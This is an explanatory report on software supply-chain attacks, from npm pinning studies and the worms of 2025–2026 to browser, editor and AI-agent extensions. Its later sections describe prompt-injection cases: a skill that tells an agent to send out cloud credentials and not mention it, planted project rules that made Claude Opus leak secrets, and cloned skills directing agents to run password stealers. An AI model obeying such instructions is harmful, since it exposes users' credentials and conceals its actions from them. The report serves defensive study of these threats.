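| Average per project | Original | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Version ranges among all dependencies | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages present in several versions | 22.38 | 23.51 |

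He and colleagues treat the first row as the attack surface, because a malicious release could enter through any range. Pinning barely changed that surface, because the typical GitHub repository in the study had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, and developers could pin only the direct ones. Meanwhile, the number of dependencies with known flaws rose by about a quarter.

The effect of pinning direct dependencies depended on how many dependencies a project had in total. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of ranges (plus one) by −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*N*), where *N* is the total number of direct and indirect dependencies. For a project with 50 dependencies, pinning reduces the number of ranges by about 17%. The benefit shrinks as *N* grows and disappears at 498. Above that, pinning increases the number of ranges, by about 13% for a project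 with 2,000 dependencies. In the study, 26% of the GitHub repositories were above the threshold.

The increase comes from how npm handles conflicts. Suppose a project depends on packages A and X, and A also depends on X and accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to 2.0.0. X has five dependencies, all with ranges. If the project also accepts a range for X, npm can install a single copy of X that satisfies both the project and A. The project then has two ranges, A has one and X has five, for a total of eight.

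Now the developer pins A, and pins X at 1.1.0. A cannot use that version of X, so npm installs a second, newer copy for it. Pinning removes the project's own two ranges, but each copy of X brings five and A brings one, so the total is now 11. Most other package managers cannot install two versions of a package side by side. He and colleagues expect that pinning in those managers neither raises nor lowers exposure much, but causes more version conflicts to resolve.

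The title *Pinning Is Futile* is a little stronger than the study's results. In the example, the extra ranges may all lead to the same five packages, which were already exposed. The researchers acknowledge that they counted opportunities for an attack, and that pinning sometimes adds new packages and sometimes only new routes to old ones. The second row of the table is more favorable to pinning. Malicious releases get in through automatic updates, which pinning reduced by 18% on average. He and colleagues give this result little weight because their model explained hardly any of the variation in updates between projects, but such a model can still detect a real average effect. For large projects, the safest reading is that pinning direct dependencies adds a lot of maintenance work for little protection.

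He and colleagues recommend that people who build applications save a lockfile instead, since it covers indirect dependencies too. For packages, where lockfiles do not carry over to users, they simulated a collective solution in which a few maintainers of important packages would pin their dependencies, review every update and pass on the good ones immediately. Everyone else would keep using ranges.

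The simulation covered about 1.6 million npm packages and modelled an attacker taking over one of the 1,000 packages whose compromise would affect the most downloads. With no defence, such an attack affected 1.93% of all npm downloads on average. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies, the figure fell by 30%. If they could also pin their indirect dependencies and pass those pins on to their users, it fell by almost 76%. With this stronger kind of pinning, just 20 packages were enough for a 51% reduction.

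These gains are close to a best case because they assume maintainers who review every update immediately and never miss a malicious one. The stronger pin also does not exist yet, because npm would have to start applying the lockfiles that package authors use. Still, funding careful reviewers for 100 packages looks easier than persuading millions of developers to review updates themselves.

### How small risks add up

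The more dependencies a project has, the more likely it is that at least one will have a malicious release. Suppose each package has the same probability *p* of having a malicious release in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that none of *n* packages has one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.0001, a value chosen only for illustration, the risk is about 0.8% a year for the 79 packages that an average npm package trusts and about 4.9% for 498 dependencies. When the risks are this small, multiplying *n* by *p* gives nearly the same answer.

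The weakest assumption is that dependencies turn malicious independently, because one person often controls several packages. PhoneGap's 463 dependencies would give 4.5%, but if the risk lies with its 276 npm accounts, the result is 2.7%. However, one stolen account could then turn several dependencies malicious on the same day. Worms are a more dangerous exception to independence, because each account a worm captures makes the next capture more likely.

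The formula also gives only the probability that a malicious release appears. Whether a project installs it depends on its version ranges and lockfile, and on how long the release stays on the registry.

### Two early failures: left-pad and event-stream

In March 2016, the same week that npm defended its install hooks, a missing package broke builds around the world. Azer Koçulu, a programmer angry that npm had given the package name `kik` to a company, withdrew more than 250 packages from the registry. One was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Major tools such as Babel depended on it indirectly, and npm saw hundreds of failed installations a minute.

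Another programmer published a working replacement as version 1.0.0 within about ten minutes. The failures continued because the package that brought left-pad into Babel had pinned version 0.0.3. A caret would not have helped, since `^0.0.3` accepts only 0.0.3. A lockfile would not have helped a fresh machine either, because it records which file to download but does not contain a copy. npm restored the old version that afternoon and later made it much harder to withdraw a published package. This was not an attack, but developers learned that a project could stop working because someone they didn't know had withdrawn an indirect dependency.

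The event-stream attack of 2018 began when Dominic Tarr, a volunteer who no longer used the package, gave publishing rights to someone who had offered to maintain it. In September the new maintainer released a version that added a dependency, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. A new patch version of flatmap-stream published on 5 October contained hidden malicious code and fell within the version range that event-stream allowed.

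The code ran when a program loaded it, so it needed no install hook. It carried out its attack only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet. According to npm, it was designed to steal the keys to accounts that held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Other programs kept working normally, and npm did not learn of the attack until 26 November, more than seven weeks later. A developer who reviewed event-stream when the new dependency first appeared would have found nothing wrong with either package.

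### The worms of 2025 and 2026

Nine years after Saccone's warning, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in much the way he had described. It entered through maintainers' accounts and added malicious post-install scripts to popular packages. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company learned of the worm on 14 September 2025 and removed more than 500 compromised packages.

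Saccone's worm would have used a developer's npm login only to spread. Shai-Hulud also searched the developer's machine for GitHub tokens and the keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts. Shai-Hulud then logged in to npm as the victim and published infected versions of the victim's other packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA told organisations to pin their dependencies to safe releases from before 16 September. This makes sense as an emergency measure, even if permanent pins do little, because the aim is to avoid releases from one period.

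A more advanced descendant, ChainDrop, appeared on 4 August 2026. Likhith (2026) reconstructed its spread in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, written for the security company StepSecurity. An attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, the maintainer of keyv, a widely used package for storing data. The attacker published an infected keyv 6.0.0 at 09:35 UTC and infected versions of ten more of Wray's packages within the hour. By 13:20 the worm had used stolen credentials to infect another 433 packages, for a total of 444 packages and 2,212 versions. Microsoft also counted more than 400 packages.

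Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed one infected package. The worm had left the original code intact and added two files and a `preinstall` hook. Each time it republished a package, it raised the patch version so that caret and tilde ranges would accept the new version. When a developer installed the package, the hook started the worm in the background, the installation finished without errors or warnings, and the package still worked.

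keyv itself was an exception, because 6.0.0 is a new major version and a project that accepted `^5.0.0` would not have taken it. The attacker dealt with this by changing the project's release settings, so that npm would offer 6.0.0 to anyone who asked for keyv without naming a version.

The infected releases also had valid provenance, a signed record of the source code and automated process that produced a package. The record was accurate because the attacker had put the malicious code into Wray's repository and let the project's normal release process publish it. Likhith explains that provenance can prove which code went into a release but not that anyone authorised it.

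Reports of the attack, such as *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), gave enormous download figures, which measure the popularity of the affected packages rather than the number of victims. keyv had about 154 million downloads a week across all its versions, and npm reverted the infected one after roughly 100 minutes. At the usual rate, keyv would have had about 1.5 million downloads in that time, many of them probably of older versions. Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories that matched the worm's method of leaking stolen data. The number of victims lies somewhere between these figures, and a single infected build server can expose a whole company's passwords.

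npm's response was much faster than in 2018. The first public warning came 43 minutes after the infected keyv appeared, and removals began about 20 minutes after that. This was still too slow for a worm that needed only an installation to spread. npm 12, which blocks dependencies' hooks by default, was four weeks old at the time, so ChainDrop presumably spread mainly through machines that still had an older version or had allowed the hooks.

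In September 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm seized npm and PyPI at the same time") (Antipov, 2026) reported the next worm, which had infected both registries. It ran only when somebody ran the code, so it did not depend on install scripts.

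## Extensions, from browsers to agent plugins

An extension is a program that runs inside another program, such as a browser or a code editor, and adds features to it. Packages with version ranges change when somebody installs or updates a project, but the browser or editor usually downloads new versions of an extension in the background. The user approves an extension once, and later versions keep the access it received then.

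The approval still applies after an extension changes owner. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) describes how the developer of The Great Suspender, a popular Chrome extension, sold it to a new owner, who released an update that contained malicious code. In 2024 other attackers got the same access by phishing extension developers and publishing updates from their accounts.

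### Firefox extensions with the user's full powers

Firefox's early extensions could do nearly everything the user could. Onarlioglu, Battal and colleagues explain in *Securing Legacy Firefox Extensions with SENTINEL* (2013) that extensions worked through XPCOM, a set of internal components for reading files, using the network and retrieving stored passwords. Firefox did not limit which components an extension could use, so a few lines of JavaScript could open a private file and send it to a stranger's server.

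*Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) appeared when one in three Firefox users had at least one extension. It mainly addresses extensions written by well-meaning developers who were not security experts. A malicious website could exploit a bug in such an extension to read and write any file or start other programs.

A study of 25 popular Firefox extensions found that 22 (88%) needed less than the full set of privileges, and 19 (76%) used functions more powerful than their work required. The second finding helps explain why Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could not just remove the unneeded powers. If an extension saves its settings through a function that can write any file, blocking that function breaks the extension, however little access it needs.

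### Chrome's permission model

Barth and colleagues proposed a new design, which Google adopted for Chrome. An extension starts in a sandbox with few permissions. Its developer lists any additional permissions it needs in a file called `manifest.json`. These cover browser functions, such as access to cookies, and the websites on which the extension will work. Chrome shows the user the requested permissions before installing the extension.

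Chrome also splits each extension into parts. A content script runs inside web pages and can read and change them, but it can use few of the browser's functions. A service worker runs in the background and can use all the functions that the manifest permits. The two parts communicate only by sending messages, so a hostile web page that exploits a bug in the content script does not automatically gain the extension's other powers.

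This defends well against buggy extensions but less well against malicious ones, because many useful extensions need broad access. An ad blocker has to work on every website, so it asks for the same permission as an extension that spies on every website. Seetharam and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of more than 300,000 extensions in which 51% asked for more access than was safe. At installation, the user has to accept the whole list of permissions or do without the extension, and people who have accepted many such lists tend to accept the next one.

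Users who read the permission list carefully can learn what an extension can do, but not who will control it next year. Chrome prompts users again if a new version needs more permissions, but an attacker who takes over an extension that already works on every website doesn't need more.

### Mozilla's optional toolkit and its forced change

Mozilla first tried to make Firefox extensions safer by offering developers the Add-on SDK, a toolkit that controlled access to XPCOM and kept an extension's parts separate. Developers had to rewrite existing extensions to use it, and few did. Onarlioglu and colleagues checked the 1,000 most popular Firefox extensions and found that only 3.4% used the toolkit, which left the rest without these restrictions.

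The researchers tried to avoid the need to rewrite old extensions. Their system, Sentinel, altered them automatically so that every request to XPCOM went through a checkpoint, which allowed or refused it according to the user's policies. A policy could, for example, block an extension from using the network once it had read the saved passwords. Sentinel stopped the attacks the researchers tried against it, but it needed a small change to Firefox, and users still had to choose the policies or accept ready-made ones.

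Mozilla eventually made the change compulsory. From 2015 it phased in a rule that it had to sign every extension before Firefox would install it, including extensions that developers distributed from their own websites. In November 2017, Firefox 57 stopped running the old extensions. Their replacement, WebExtensions, closely resembled Chrome's system. Firefox 57 also dropped the Add-on SDK, so the few developers who had adopted it had to rewrite their extensions too.

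Many developers objected. Some did not want to submit private extensions to Mozilla or depend on its approval. Others pointed out that the new system lacked functions their extensions needed, so rewriting them would not make them work. Extensions had been able to change almost any part of Firefox, including its menus and toolbars, but now they could do only what Mozilla's functions allowed. Classic Theme Restorer, which gave Firefox back its earlier appearance, had to be discontinued. The download manager DownThemAll returned two years later with fewer features.

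Central control also meant that a single failure could affect every Firefox user. In May 2019 a certificate that Firefox used to check Mozilla's signatures expired, and most people's extensions stopped working until Mozilla distributed a fix. Despite these drawbacks, central control let Mozilla remove the old powers from every extension in current versions of Firefox. Only about one in thirty popular extensions had adopted the earlier voluntary toolkit.

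### What Chrome's store review catches

Google's Chrome Web Store reviews extensions, but for years an extension could pass the review and then download more code from its author's server. Google announced new rules, called Manifest V3, in 2019 and began phasing out the old ones in 2022. Under the new rules, the package an author submits must contain all of the extension's code. The rules also forbid an extension from turning text into code while it runs, which would be another way to hide code from reviewers.

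Manifest V3 also removed a function that let extensions inspect and alter all network traffic as it passed. Extensions must now give Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance. This limits how much private data they can read, but developers of ad blockers complained that it also limits what they can block.

The ban on remotely hosted code works only as well as the review. For *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) collected 366,617 extensions from the store between March 2020 and March 2024, with labels showing why Google had removed some of them. By the end, 52% had left the store. Google had taken down 79% of those, or about 41% of the collection, for breaking its rules. Most were not dangerous, since Google labelled only 5,647 as malware, about 1.5% of the collection.

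The researchers then built a tool to find extensions that behaved alike. It compared the extensions' manifests and the browser functions they called, and ran their code in a sandbox to find calls that were not obvious from reading it. They found that 86% of rule-breaking extensions were identical or extremely similar to ones Google had already taken down. Another 17,021 extensions still in the store closely resembled ones Google had removed earlier. Google took months or even years to remove an extension after its author published the offending version.

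These findings are about rule-breaking in general. In the largest groups of similar extensions, 83% only replaced the new tab page. Similarity is also a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a criminal can copy an honest extension. The researchers checked 180 cases by hand before reporting them to Google. These included 23 empty extensions published from Google's own corporate accounts, all of which soon disappeared from the store.

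Outside antivirus tools would have done little to catch malicious extensions. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, for the extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and no antivirus program had flagged another 3%. Google's reviewers were often the only people who had noticed these extensions. They could also act on what they found, since Chrome can disable malware that is already installed.

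More recently, Seetharam and colleagues examined 5,551 Chrome extensions with AI-related names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025. They found 154 malicious extensions (2.8%) that nobody had reported. This figure doesn't represent the whole store, because they chose a fashionable subject likely to attract criminals. Some of the extensions posed as search tools for Claude, ChatGPT or Perplexity. Others were harmless until an update added malicious code. The ban on remote code does not prevent this, because the code is inside the updated package.

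### Extensions in code editors

Code editors never went through a change like Firefox's. Extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's popular editor, run with the user's full permissions, as Firefox's once did. Many need this access to start compilers and read whole projects. But a malicious extension can also read SSH keys and cloud credentials, which Chrome's sandbox normally keeps out of an extension's reach.

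Attackers already use the same trick of starting harmlessly. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious VS Code Extensions Steal Code From 17K Developers* describes an attacker who published working extensions, waited for good reviews and then added malicious code in a silent update. One of them, C++ Playground, started whenever VS Code did and monitored every change to C++ files. Microsoft removed the extension from its store, but it remained available in Open VSX, a separate store that serves several newer editors.

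Those editors, which include Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity, are built on VS Code and inherited a file that recommends extensions. *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, by the security company Koi, describes how the editors recommended extensions that did not exist in Open VSX. Anyone could have registered their names. A developer with the PostgreSQL database installed, for example, would have seen a recommendation for a PostgreSQL extension that a stranger could have written. Koi uploaded a placeholder under that extension's name.

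In October 2026 an attacker distributed malicious code under a name that already belonged to someone. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October. At most 5,000 users received it. The extension collected details about the machine, added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login, and tried to open a connection the attacker could use to return later.

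The damage was probably smaller than the attacker intended. Enabling remote login required administrator rights that the extension usually lacked, and the malicious code contained errors. Even so, uninstalling the extension did not remove the key or the background scripts. To clean up on Windows, Cursor told users to run another downloaded script as administrator, with PowerShell's usual restrictions switched off.

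The break-in had begun at a supplier, according to Cursor's later account, which Rojas (2026) relays in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. An attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, a company that ran AI models for it. The key opened a shared storage area, where the attacker found credentials for some of Cursor's internal services. The attacker used one of these to place the altered extension on the cache from which Cursor's marketplace served its files. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that Cursor published this account on 13 November and that the attackers also reached customer data.

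Developers could not have avoided this attack by choosing their extensions carefully. They asked for the right extension from the right publisher, and neither Anthropic's release nor Open VSX had been compromised. Chrome partly protects against this kind of substitution by deriving an extension's ID from its publisher's public key. An intruder who controlled only a download cache could not put different code under the same ID without the private key. No such check stopped Cursor's editor from installing the altered files.

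It is also hard to establish what happened while an incident is still going on. In its first notice, Cursor named one affected version, 2.1.313, and reported no evidence that any other was affected, but it later added version 2.1.312 to the warning.

### What agents' skills and plugins can contain

Coding agents have extensions of their own. A skill is a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, written in ordinary language in a file called `SKILL.md`, sometimes with scripts alongside. The harness gives these instructions to the model when the task calls for them. A plugin can bundle skills with other components. Red Hat (2026) lists what a plugin for Claude Code may include:

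- Session hooks are commands that run automatically whenever the user starts a session, before the user has typed anything.
- Scripts run with the user's full permissions and without any involvement from the model.
- MCP settings connect the agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The program that provides the tools, called an MCP server, may run on somebody else's computer.
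- Skill files become part of the model's instructions.

Red Hat says Claude Code's plugins have no central vetting, code signing or sandbox. Users approve the installation as a whole and may not realise that a skill can call a command, which can run a script, which can contact an outside server. That server's owner can change its responses without changing the plugin, so a reviewer who reads the plugin will see no difference.

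Skill files are the newest part of the problem. A program that scans code for dangerous functions won't detect malicious instructions written in plain English. Red Hat gives the example of a skill for checking a project's configuration. The malicious version adds a few sentences that tell the model to read the user's cloud credentials first and include them in a request to a website. They describe this step as necessary for accuracy and tell the model not to mention it. Unit 42 similarly says that skills can misuse an agent's access to files, the shell and stored passwords without exploiting any bug, because the agent carries out the instructions with its own permissions.

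Malicious instructions can also enter through a legitimate plugin. Hookify, which Anthropic distributes in its official marketplace, read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel the model treated as trusted. Red Hat reports that researchers at Pluto Security disguised five malicious instructions as ordinary project rules and tested them on Claude Opus 4.6. The model leaked secrets in all five cases and never flagged the instructions as an attack.

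Anthropic closed the report because the plugin was working as designed. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it, and Anthropic regards the instructions inside a trusted folder as trusted too. This policy is consistent, and a developer who trusts a project enough to run its code has already accepted a similar risk, but many developers open a project to find out whether they want to run it.

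Configuration files can also keep malware on a machine after the infected package is deleted. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that worms related to Shai-Hulud add session hooks to Claude Code's settings, or tasks to VS Code's. Deleting the package does not remove these entries, so the malicious code runs again when the developer next starts a session or opens the folder.

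### What developers put in agents' configuration files

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' configuration files leave versions unpinned or approve commands in advance. Kapner also wrote Red Hat's guide to plugins, so the two sources are not independent. The researchers found 9,295 candidate public GitHub repositories through project descriptions, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They discarded about two thirds, mostly because these had few or no relevant components.

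This left 3,171 repositories. Of these, 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were what the researchers call setups, which combine at least two kinds of component. They scanned the files in September 2026 and found the following in the setups:

| Finding | Share of all 2,660 setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a pinned version | 9.8% (260) | 24.5% of 1,063 |
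| Settings that approve a broad class of commands | 2.5% (67) | 12.6% of 533 |
| Skills that approve broad use of tools | 3.8% (101) | 5.1% of 1,988 |
| At least one of these | 15.4% (409) | |

A typical unpinned declaration is `npx -y @scope/server`, which fetches a package and runs it. The `-y` flag skips any prompt to confirm the installation. Without a version number, the same line can run different code next month, although npm may reuse a copy it has already downloaded. The other setups with MCP components did not necessarily pin everything, because a remote server has no package version to pin.

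One broad approval, `Bash(python:*)`, lets the agent run any Python program without asking. A developer may have good reasons to allow this, especially inside a sandbox. Kapner and colleagues recorded the files' contents but did not test whether other settings overrode the approvals or whether anyone had been harmed.

Their checks were unusually thorough in some respects and uncovered a mistake. Two separate programs had both treated permission to run the search tool `find` as permission to run any command, because `find` can start other programs. But Claude Code's documentation excludes that use from the approval, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. One author also reviewed the results by hand and agreed with 93.3% of the labels overall, but only 70.7% of those that had needed a model's judgement.

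The percentages describe projects that advertise or share their agent settings. Private company projects could be better or worse. The researchers also did not check the packages' indirect dependencies, which a pin does not cover.

### Malicious and cloned skills

Criminals began publishing malicious skills in registries almost as soon as the registries became popular. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, between 27 January and 1 February 2026. The skills were on GitHub and OpenClaw's official registry, and many were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media. Their documentation tricked people into downloading malware, much as ClickFix pages do.

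Estimates of how common such skills are vary widely. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first few weeks carried malicious code. Trent cites a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The first figure comes from a period when attackers were flooding a new registry, and the second counts only confirmed cases. Neither measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on which skills people choose.

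Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a July 2026 campaign in which an attacker made malicious skills look like popular ones. The attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a similar name. Skills from this copy appeared on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, on 5 July. At that point they were identical to the genuine skills, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong.

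Six days later the attacker added malicious setup instructions in a separate document, which an agent would open only if it needed to install Paperclip. Several harmless-looking skills directed agents to it. The document told agents to avoid the genuine npm package and instead download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The skills were already on the registry's trending list that day.

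By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. The registry counts installs, not people, and several of the skills had close to 300,000 each, so the total probably includes many of the same installations several times. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attacker robbed.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. The comparison is small but fairly clean, because the same person was stealing the same kinds of data over the same period. Companies and volunteers have spent years building tools to watch PyPI for malicious packages, and skill registries are much newer.

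Zenity Labs found the campaign's malicious skills by running a large batch of skills in a test environment and watching what the agents did, which qualifies Red Hat's claim that malicious skill files have no automated defence. Observing an agent as it follows a skill's instructions can catch theft that a scanner may miss if it only reads the files. An attacker can still hide instructions that take effect only in circumstances the test does not reproduce.

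Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of the report, but users had to delete the copies on their own machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published on 7 August, adds that the researchers had found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had reserved.

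### The flaw in plugin pinning

A plugin marketplace can protect users from later changes by pinning a plugin to a commit, one exact state of its source code. A reviewer can then examine that state, and users should receive the same files. In September 2026 the company AIR Security disclosed that four coding agents did not enforce pinning properly. Trent names them as Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

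The agents requested the pinned commit but did not check that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything. Trent describes a demonstration by the researchers but reports no actual attack.

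AIR Security had reported the problem in June. By the time the problem became public, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, but Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it and directed users to Antigravity.

A month before the disclosure, Red Hat had written that Claude Code plugins had no version pinning and that a user who reinstalled one would get the newest version. That conflicts with Trent's account, though Red Hat may have been describing marketplaces that do not specify a commit. In either case, a user could not assume that an installed plugin was the code somebody had reviewed.

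### How the two histories compare

Many features of agents' plugins resemble those of browser extensions before Mozilla and Google restricted them:

| | Browser extensions | Agents' skills and plugins in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Originally the user's full powers in Firefox; now a sandbox and a list of permissions | The agent's powers, which are often the user's full powers |
| What the user approves | The listed permissions, and any later additions | The whole installation, though the agent may ask about single actions |
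| Review | Google reviews extensions; Mozilla signs them | No central vetting or signing for Claude Code plugins, according to Red Hat |
| Code from elsewhere | Chrome forbids it | Outside servers and skill instructions can bring it in |
| Updates | Automatic | Automatic by default in Claude Code and Codex |
| After discovery | Chrome can disable installed malware | Users had to delete the cloned Paperclip skills themselves |

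Browsers have changed less on updates than on anything else in the table. Chrome and Firefox reduced what an extension can do and made its code easier to inspect, but an automatic update can still make a trusted extension malicious overnight. Switching off automatic updates would also stop security fixes, as pinning a version does.

Permissions are harder to copy. Barth and colleagues showed that most extensions needed only some of their powers, and Chrome could then withhold the rest. A text-only skill has no powers of its own to withhold, because it works by influencing an agent that already has them. To restrict the skill, the harness would have to restrict the agent while it follows the skill's instructions.

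Kapner and colleagues explain that the `allowed-tools` field in a Claude Code skill approves the listed tools in advance and leaves the others available. The approval ends when the user sends the next message, and any rules that forbid a tool still apply. The field resembles the permission list in a Chrome manifest, but a Chrome extension with an empty list can do very little, while leaving `allowed-tools` empty does not limit what an agent can do with the skill.

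Mozilla also controlled Firefox, the browser in which most people used the old extensions, so it could end support for them there with one release. Related browsers such as Waterfox and Pale Moon kept running them but had far fewer users. No company has that kind of control over skills, because several companies' agents can read the same skill files and developers can copy those files between projects without a registry. Anthropic or OpenAI could impose stricter rules in its own harness, but developers who disliked the rules could take their skills to another agent.

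## How coding agents install software

Coding agents install ordinary packages even without the skills and plugins that a developer can choose to add. There are three ways they can pick up developers' habits of running unverified code.

One way developers' past choices reach coding agents is through the public code and discussions that models are trained on. In these, people name the packages and versions they were using at the time, and a model may repeat those choices years later. Tests that give a model a programming question but no tools show this most clearly, because the model has to answer from its training.

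Agents also read the documents in a project, such as its list of dependencies and its README, which usually explains how to install the project. If a document names a bad package, the agent may install it regardless of what the model learned in training. Bagmar and Saraf tested this by putting bad instructions into otherwise ordinary projects.

The user's machine matters too. As Monperrus explains in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (2026), an agent works with the developer's credentials and file permissions, and so does any piped installer it runs because a README recommends it. The machine also supplies the harness, the package manager and their settings. Two experiments help separate their effects from the model's. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) compared settings where a tool looks up a package's newest version with one where no tool does. Bagmar and Saraf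 ran the same model on the same project in two different harnesses.

### Versions that models remember

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. The models had no tools. When asked for a version number beside each imported package, they included at least one release with a known flaw in 37% to 56% of answers, depending on the model.

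The models tended to choose the same releases. For example, 43% of the version numbers they gave for numpy, a package for numerical work, were 1.24.3. The chosen releases typically came out 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended, so the models had probably seen newer ones. In 72% to 91% of cases, the flaw was public before the training data ended. Wang and colleagues attribute the choices to the training data. This is plausible, since a popular release appears in thousands of people's code and the warning about it in far fewer places, but they did not examine the data.

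These percentages overstate the everyday risk, because the study used only questions about packages with at least one recorded flaw. The format of the request also mattered. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of packages when asked to put it next to each import, but for only 6% when asked for a separate requirements file. Without a version, pip installs the newest release.

General instructions to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. Supplying version information from outside the model reduced the number of flawed releases substantially.

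### Versions that agents look up

Unlike the models in that study, an agent can check a registry before it specifies a version. Sharma and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems (a language or platform together with its packages). Each task described a feature, such as a Python script for heavy matrix calculations, and never mentioned dependencies. Both agents did every task three times.

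The researchers call a dependency stale if the project's declaration rules out the latest release. An old pin is therefore stale, but a range that includes the latest release is not. They set aside runs in which the agent never declared the expected package. In the rest, Opus declared a stale version 29% of the time and DeepSeek 39%:

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
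|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 | 54 of 139 |

GitHub Actions is a service that builds and tests projects automatically. A project's settings file lists reusable steps by name and version, and no command adds a step and looks up its newest version. Both agents typed the versions from memory, and every run included stale ones. For instance, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the totals fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

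In Python, Go and JavaScript, the agents mostly ran commands that fetch the latest release and record it in the project. The stale Cargo runs occurred when an agent typed a version instead of using Cargo's command. In Maven, the agents had to look up versions themselves. Opus checked Maven's central registry before writing the project file in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly for a single framework.

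The same model therefore used outdated versions in one ecosystem and current versions in another, and the main difference was whether a tool supplied the version. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tooling, though, because people usually write GitHub Actions versions in the short form `v4`, and the agents may have been copying that convention as well as an old number. npm's perfect record is also based on only 17 runs.

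Looking up a version did not always help. DeepSeek twice used an out-of-date search index. In another run it found the latest release of a database driver but chose a much older one "for predictability". Other old versions were sensible choices, as when both agents pinned an older Go package because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. A stale version is not necessarily flawed, and Sharma and colleagues did not count how many had known flaws.

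### A tool that blocks old versions

YUL is also the name of a program that Sharma and colleagues built to stop agents from declaring stale dependencies. When an agent tries to change a project file or run an install command that pins a version, the program checks each dependency against the registry. If the version is stale or the package does not exist, the program blocks the change and reports the problem to the agent, which tries again.

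The researchers repeated all the tasks with the program running. Opus started with a stale version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek started with a stale version in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 (96%). Two of the three Opus failures came from a section of Cargo's project file that the program did not read. In the third, Opus deliberately chose an older version for compatibility.

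Both DeepSeek failures happened because the model rejected the correction. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and in 11 runs its reasoning mentioned a possible prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent reads. In one run, it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist." Opus accepted the same kind of message without objection. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat such messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode presented them as tool errors without identifying their source. DeepSeek's suspicion was mistaken here, but an agent needs the same suspicion to resist real prompt injections.

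Requiring the newest release is also risky. During the ChainDrop attack, the infected release of keyv was the newest one for about 100 minutes, and a program with this rule would have steered agents towards it. A cooldown would have stopped agents from installing it during that time.

### Invented package names

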